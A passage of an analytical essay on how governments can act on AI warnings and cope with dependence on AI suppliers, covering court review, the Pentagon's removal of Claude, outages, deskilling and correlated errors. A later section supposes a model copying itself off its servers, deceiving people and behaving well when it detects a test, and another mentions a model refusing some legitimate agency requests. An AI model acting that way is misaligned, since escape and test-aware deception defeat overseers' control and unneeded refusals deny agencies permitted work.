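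The judge ruled in May 2026 that the cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection, and that DOGE had no authority to make them. Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined* reports that the judge permanently barred the government from enforcing the cancellations. The government would presumably have lost even if Fox had chosen the same grants by hand. Feldesman's *Federal Court Orders Reinstatement of More Than 1,400 NEH Grants* notes that the judge held that using AI did not excuse unconstitutional conduct. Other courts do not have to follow a district judge's ruling, but the reasoning on this point is hardly controversial.

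Records were also important in the grants case. The judge could compare ChatGPT's answers line by line with the descriptions Fox had given it, because both were saved in a spreadsheet. McDonald's email showed who had really decided. If the staff had kept only a list of cancelled grants, the plaintiffs would have found it much harder to prove what had happened.

### Whether legal review slows governments down

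Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule argue in *Terror in the Balance* (2007) that courts should largely stay out of emergencies, because judges know less than the government about a threat and have no good way to tell sensible measures from excessive ones. Officials who expect a lawsuit may also hesitate. In an AI crisis, a delay of a few hours could be very harmful, and an agency lawyer who has read about Robodebt might reasonably ask for another day to check the evidence.

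However, lawsuits often do not stop a government from acting. A trade court ruled against the IEEPA tariffs in May 2025. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the lower courts suspended their own rulings, so the tariffs stayed in place until the Supreme Court decided the case in February 2026. The humanities grant holders waited 13 months for their judgment. Reviews like these barely slow the government down, but they also give little protection to a data centre owner, who could go bankrupt before the court rules.

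Supporters of review argue that it prevents mistakes and makes people more willing to obey. The agency needs the owner's cooperation because the owner's engineers know how to shut the building down safely and which customers use it to run hospitals. An owner who expects a fair hearing the next day has less reason to obstruct the order that night. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), based on interviews in Chicago, Tom Tyler found that people were more likely to obey the law if they thought the authorities followed fair procedures. Companies may be more calculating, but they would also rather lose one day's business and then get a hearing than face a shutdown with no set end.

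Whether to check before acting depends mainly on how long the check takes. Let *p* be the chance that the warning is right, *C* the cost of a mistaken shutdown, *c* the share of mistaken shutdowns that a check would prevent, *h* the harm that a real runaway system does each hour and *t* the length of the check in hours. If the check never blocks a correct order, it is worth doing when

(1 − *p*) × *c* × *C* > *p* × *h* × *t*.

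Suppose a mistaken shutdown costs £300 million, a check beforehand prevents half of all mistaken shutdowns, and a runaway system does £20 million of harm an hour. (These figures are invented.) If there is a 60 per cent chance that the system is runaway, the check saves an average of 0.4 × 0.5 × £300 million = £60 million, while the delay costs an average of 0.6 × £20 million = £12 million an hour. The check is therefore worth doing if it takes less than five hours. An hour's review by a second official is easily justified, but a two-day hearing before the shutdown is not.

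A quick review after the shutdown can actually make it easier to act. In the earlier example, shutting down a large data centre cost £300 million, would prevent £1 billion of harm and was worthwhile above a 30 per cent chance. Suppose the £300 million comes from ten days offline at £30 million a day, and a reviewer can reliably spot a mistake within one day. A mistaken shutdown then costs only £30 million. A correct one still gains £700 million overall, so the government should act when

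700*p* > 30 × (1 − *p*),

which is true above about 4 per cent. Real reviewers would be less reliable, and some might switch a dangerous system back on. Even so, officials can afford to act on much weaker evidence when somebody will correct their mistakes the next day.

### Acting first and reviewing soon afterwards

A law for AI emergencies could therefore allow a fast order and attach the review to it automatically. For the data centre, it might work like this (the times are only an illustration):

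1. *8 p.m.* The tool gives its warning. Software saves the data, the question, the answer and the version of the model in a log that the agency's staff cannot alter.
2. *9 p.m.* A second official studies the traffic without seeing the tool's estimate, while a colleague telephones the owner.
3. *10 p.m.* The official whom the law names signs the order with a page of reasons. The owner and an on-call judge receive copies.
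4. *Midnight.* The owner's staff shut down the centre, after copying whatever they can safely copy.
5. *Within 24 hours.* The judge hears both sides, with help from an independent technical expert.
6. *After 72 hours.* The order expires unless the judge has extended it.
7. *Within three months.* An outside body publishes a report on whether the warning was right.

The log is probably the easiest of these safeguards to adopt, because software can write it without slowing anyone down. It should record what the officials saw as well as what the tool produced. Otherwise a judge might find a careful 12-page analysis in the log and never learn that the official had read only the headline figure. The copying in the fourth step matters because switching off a computer erases its working memory, which may hold the best evidence about whether the AI system was out of control. If copying would take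 too long or let the system spread, the staff could disconnect the network cables first and leave the machines running.

Expiry dates work badly if the people who use a power can also renew it. American national emergencies end after a year unless the president extends them, and presidents routinely do. The US Supreme Court noted that dozens of emergencies declared under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act are still in effect, including one declared over four decades ago because of the Iranian hostage crisis. In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), Bruce Ackerman proposed requiring a legislature to approve each extension of emergency powers by a larger majority than the last. Requiring a judge's approval would be simpler for extending an order against one building.

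Secrecy makes a quick hearing harder. The agency may not want to reveal how it detected the system, because developers, attackers or the AI system itself could then learn to avoid detection. British courts handle a similar problem in some terrorism cases by having a security-cleared lawyer, called a special advocate, see the secret evidence and argue on behalf of the person who cannot see it. An AI case would also need a technical expert whom the court had vetted beforehand, because clearances take a long time.

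The review also has to cover more than the individual order. In the Robodebt tribunal cases, people won their appeals while the department went on using the same method. A law could require the agency to send every adverse ruling to a minister and an outside auditor. It could also suspend the tool automatically if, say, reviewers overturned three of its last five shutdowns. Compensating owners who had done nothing wrong would also help, because they would be less likely to resist and the agency would have a financial reason to avoid false alarms.

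In the fastest crises, even the four hours between 8 p.m. and midnight would be too long. Most of the legal work would then have to happen months earlier, when the government adopted a threshold for shutting down a data centre. Parliament could debate the threshold, companies could comment on it, and a court could rule on whether it was lawful before anyone had to use it. When events crossed the threshold, the operator could disconnect the centre within minutes, and the judge would still hear the owner the next day.

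## What happens when a government depends on AI it does not control

Officials can have the legal power to act and a tool that has passed every check, and still lose access to the tool when they need it. Critics warn that governments could lose their AI suppliers, that agencies using the same tools could make the same errors, and that staff could lose their skills. Real cases now provide evidence about most of these warnings.

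### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. By early 2026, Claude was the only AI service the Defense Department allowed for confidential work, according to heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*. It was also part of Maven, a system the software company Palantir built to sort intelligence and help the military prioritise targets.

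The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the relationship between the department and Anthropic broke down. In autumn 2025, the department told Anthropic to remove its restrictions on military use of Claude and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible.

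The department held that no supplier should be able to veto military operations. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) defends this view and argues that commanders face uncertainty if an essential supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product.

On 24 February 2026, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would either declare the company a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. He was threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

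Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, except for agencies such as the Defense Department, which had six months to stop. Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with the company, and in early March he declared it a supply chain risk under two laws.

| Agency | What happened to its use of Claude |
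|---|---|
| General Services Administration | Suspended it at once on the shared USAi platform |
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked it at once |
| Treasury | Had removed it by the end of the following week |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | Told teams to pause work that used it |
| Health and Human Services | Announced that it would disable it, and on 2 March told staff to find out what depended on it |
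| Defense Department | Kept using it, then finished removing it by early October |

Health officials were checking what depended on the model only after they were ordered to stop using it, so they presumably had no plan for losing it. The Defense Department could not stop at once because it was fighting a war. McNamee, citing the Washington Post, reported that Claude remained a key part of the campaign in Iran while the military waited for a replacement.

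Removing Claude took about seven months. The department missed its end-of-August target because Claude was built into several systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026). Scientific American explains that engineers have to remove each connection separately and that the replacement needs its own security approval. Staff who have learned where Claude tends to go wrong also have to learn how a different model behaves.

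The department now uses models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, along with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said the change had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*), and the department's technology chief, Emil Michael, was equally positive. Neither is neutral, because Palantir sells the system and Michael had negotiated with Anthropic and written the case against it. But Michael admitted to Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) that relying on a single model had been a mistake, with or without a dispute.

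Two courts have reached different conclusions. The California judge suspended the measures in March and ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. That ruling struck down one of the two designations and blocked the government-wide ban, but left the department free to choose its suppliers. In September, an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear it.

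### What a supplier can switch off

Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. The evidence in the California case did not support this. Anthropic only hands over the model, and once it is running on the department's systems, the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see what staff ask it. The government later dropped the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

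That risk was enough for the appeals court. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority did not think the company had bad motives, but held that the law did not require them.

A government with its own copy of a model is fairly safe from sudden withdrawal, but the copy goes out of date. An agency that reaches the model over the internet is much more exposed, because the company can cut it off or change the model overnight. A commercial model's safeguards can also block some of an agency's work. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using an ordinary commercial version of Claude that refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this, but an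 agency that discovered the problem at the start of an epidemic would have lost time.

The American government relied on Claude more than on any other model for secret work, yet in the dispute it still punished the company that made it. This is some evidence against critics who expect governments to go easy on suppliers they depend on. But the government punished the company for wanting more limits on the use of AI, whereas the critics worry that officials will be unwilling to impose limits themselves. The government also took the model away from its own agencies, and a contract that protected them only against the supplier would not have helped.

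### Outages

Suppliers can also fail by accident. On 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud computing centres in Virginia disrupted services around the world, including those of Britain's tax authority. Amazon traced it to a clash between automated programs that left an internet address record blank, so other software could not find an important database. Engineers restored the record in about three hours, but full recovery took most of the day.

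In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update to a product that protects computers from attack. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but it had already crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and staff had to repair many of them by hand. The failure disrupted emergency call centres in several American states and the software that many English doctors use for appointments and records. An AI monitor with similar access to government machines could fail in the same way.

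Systems that governments run themselves can also fail. In September 2025, a battery fire at a South Korean government data centre shut down more than 600 public systems and destroyed a store of civil servants' files that had no outside backup.

None of these incidents began with a frontier model, but many agencies reach such models through the same cloud companies. A good record on ordinary days may also be a poor guide to reliability in an AI crisis, which could involve an attack on the cloud itself and would lead many worried people to use the same few models at once.

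### Loss of skill

The best-known measurement of skill loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, covers 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. It compares the examinations they did without AI in the three months before its introduction with those they did without it in the three months after.

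| Examinations | Number | Share in which doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The adenoma detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 10.5), so doctors detected adenomas in about 60 fewer patients per 1,000. They may have become less attentive when they had no software to prompt them.

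However, the researchers did not assign patients to the two periods at random. The centres also did 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, so doctors may have missed more because they were busier. The last row of the table shows that, even with AI, the doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of patients than they had unaided a few months earlier, which suggests that the patients or working conditions had changed. The study gives governments a good reason to measure skill loss among their own staff, but its figures are a poor estimate of how large that loss would be.

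Sometimes the bigger problem is that too few staff remain to do the work without AI. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours. If each of the 50 worked 80 hours, that cuts 4,000 hours of work to four. Sankar has a commercial interest in the claim, but even if the true saving is a tenth of that, one planner who had kept every skill could not do the old team's work if the software failed. The same would apply to a crisis centre that had cut its analysts because a model could summarise their reports.

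### When every office makes the same mistake

Suppose five offices judge an attack, instead of the three in the earlier example, and each is wrong 10 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are fully independent, all five will be wrong together in one case in 100,000 (0.1⁵). If they all rely on one model, that could happen in as many as one case in ten.

Most real arrangements lie between these extremes, but even a little shared error removes most of the protection. Suppose something fools all five offices at once in a share *q* of cases, and that otherwise they err independently at a rate *r*. Each office's total error rate is still 10 per cent, so *q* + (1 − *q*)*r* = 0.1. The chance that all five are wrong is then

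*q* + (1 − *q*)*r*⁵.

| Share of each office's errors that come from the common source | All five offices are wrong |
|---|---|
| None | 1 time in 100,000 |
| 1% | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 10% | about 1 in 100 |
| 50% | about 1 in 20 |
| All | 1 in 10 |

If only a tenth of each office's mistakes come from a common source, a unanimous mistake is about 1,000 times as likely as it would be if the offices' mistakes were fully independent. Before AI, that source might have been a false intelligence report, and now it could also be an AI model.

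Using models from different companies gives a government limited protection against errors, because the models often make the same ones. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Keeping one office that reaches its judgements without AI may therefore protect a government more than adding a third or fourth model.

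### When the suspect model runs the government's tools

In an AI crisis, unlike a flood or an ordinary outage, a government may depend on the system causing the emergency to help it respond. Suppose a company reports that one of its models has been copying itself to other computers, and the government uses the same model to merge situation reports, search its networks for flaws and draft orders. Ministers would have to choose between pausing the model, which would remove those tools at the start of the emergency, and continuing to use it, which could mean taking advice from the system they are trying to contain.

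If a copy of an AI model escapes, the effect on a government using the same model depends partly on where the government's copy runs. A copy on a separate government network cannot receive instructions from the escaped copy, and the company cannot change it. But both copies had the same training, so if the escaped copy deceives people because of something it learned in training, the government's copy may do so too. An attacker who has found a way to manipulate one copy can probably manipulate the others. If the government instead uses the model through the company's servers, the company might shut it down for everyone while it investigates.

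The choice also depends on what the government could use instead. Let *p* be the chance that the model's advice is compromised, *B* the daily benefit of the tools if it is sound, *H* the daily harm if it is not, and *F* the daily benefit of the best fallback. Keeping the model is better only if (1 − *p*)*B* − *pH* is greater than *F*, which means

*p* < (*B* − *F*)/(*B* + *H*).

Suppose, using invented figures, that an AI model is worth £10 million a day to a government if it is sound and does £90 million of harm a day if it is compromised. A government with no fallback should keep using the model if the chance of compromise is below 10 per cent, but one with a fallback worth £8 million a day should switch once the chance passes 2 per cent. At 5 per cent, a government without a fallback would be right to keep using a model it had good reason to suspect, and would gain an average of £5 million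 a day instead of the £8 million a fallback would provide.

Ministers can decide task by task whether to keep using the model. They could let it go on finding software flaws, because an engineer can confirm that a flaw is real, although nobody would know which flaws it had left out. They should stop using it for advice that people can't check quickly, especially on whether the escaped model is dangerous. They could also remove its ability to change files or send messages. An agency could do this within hours only if it already had a list of what the model was connected to.

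Testing the suspect model would not be conclusive, because a deceptive model might behave well when it detects a test. The government also might not have a tool strong enough to investigate with. Companies hold stronger models than they release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. If the escaped system is an unreleased model, the only tool that can match it may belong to the company responsible for the emergency.

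### Remedies and what they cost

The Defense Department's remedy was to have several suppliers. This protects against a dispute or an outage at one company, provided the models do not run on the same cloud. But the government has to pay for security approval, connections and training for each model, and staff who use several may know none of them well. This approach also works only if there are several good suppliers, which is one reason Vaintrob wants the government to look for ways to keep the market for frontier models from becoming too concentrated.

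An open-weight model on the government's own computers is the best protection against withdrawal, because nobody can take it back. It is usually less capable than the best commercial models, and some of the strongest come from Chinese companies that an American or British agency may be unwilling to trust. The government also has to pay for reserve computers that mostly stand idle. Suppose the reserve costs £20 million a year and would be worth £240 million in a crisis (£8 million a day for 30 days). It pays for itself if the chance of needing it is above about 8 per cent a year. A government could lower the bill by using the reserve for routine tasks, which would also show whether it still works.

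Contracts can require a supplier to give notice before it withdraws a model, keep providing it for a set period and help the government switch to another. Suppliers will charge for this, but they may not resist it much. Anthropic, for example, repeatedly offered to help the Defense Department replace Claude. It is harder to decide whether a contract should also let the government use the model for anything lawful. Such a clause removes the risk of a refusal, but it doesn't make the model any better at a task its developer considers it unfit for. The dissenting judge in the appeals court warned that Anthropic's successor would now have to accept the government's terms or risk the same designation. Such a supplier might also disclose less about what its model does badly.

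In-house testing is already normal for secret work. Before the Defense Department used a new version of Claude, the department's staff and the cloud companies gave the model realistic tasks and compared its answers with earlier results and with people's answers. Anthropic did not supervise these tests. The tests can reveal errors and unwanted refusals, and they make it easier to judge a replacement. But they need scarce experts, delay each upgrade, and offer limited protection against hidden behaviour. The government conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but that does not show that such models are safe.

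Drills without AI probably take the fewest resources of these remedies. Judging by the British Copilot trial, each person would lose about 26 minutes by working without the tool one day a month. This should help people keep up their drafting and checking skills. A team that now handles far more reports than it could ever read needs to practise deciding what to leave undone instead. Managers should score the drills, or they would not notice a slow decline in skill like the one the Polish researchers were looking for.

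Only some of these remedies help when the government distrusts the model itself. A second supplier or an open-weight model held in reserve would give ministers something to switch to, and drills would make the first hours less chaotic. A supplier's promise to keep providing the model would not help, because the government might not want to use it.

### Governments without the tools

A government that has not adopted AI has a real advantage, because it has no AI tools to lose. If a company loses control of a model, ministers can order a pause without disabling their own crisis centre.

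But they would still depend on the company to tell them which model had escaped, what it could do and whether the company had stopped it, and they would have few ways of checking the answers. Australia was in roughly this position after the Medicare breach. A government could ask a rival company for a second opinion, but the rival would have its own reasons to make the incident sound better or worse.

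Avoiding AI would also give a government less independence than it seems to. Part of the Defense Department used Claude through Palantir's product, and a ministry that bans AI may still buy services from contractors who use it. Hospitals, banks and power companies will use it too. A pause in the AI service that doesn't affect the ministry directly could still stop a hospital from scheduling operations, and officials with no experience of the model would find it harder to predict the damage.

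A government can build expertise in AI without relying on it more. The work of Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, is useful even if other departments do not use the models it tests. A government could pay for that kind of expertise first, then add AI tools only for work it has tried doing without them. In an emergency it would still need records from the company that supplies the tools, but its staff would know which ones to request.
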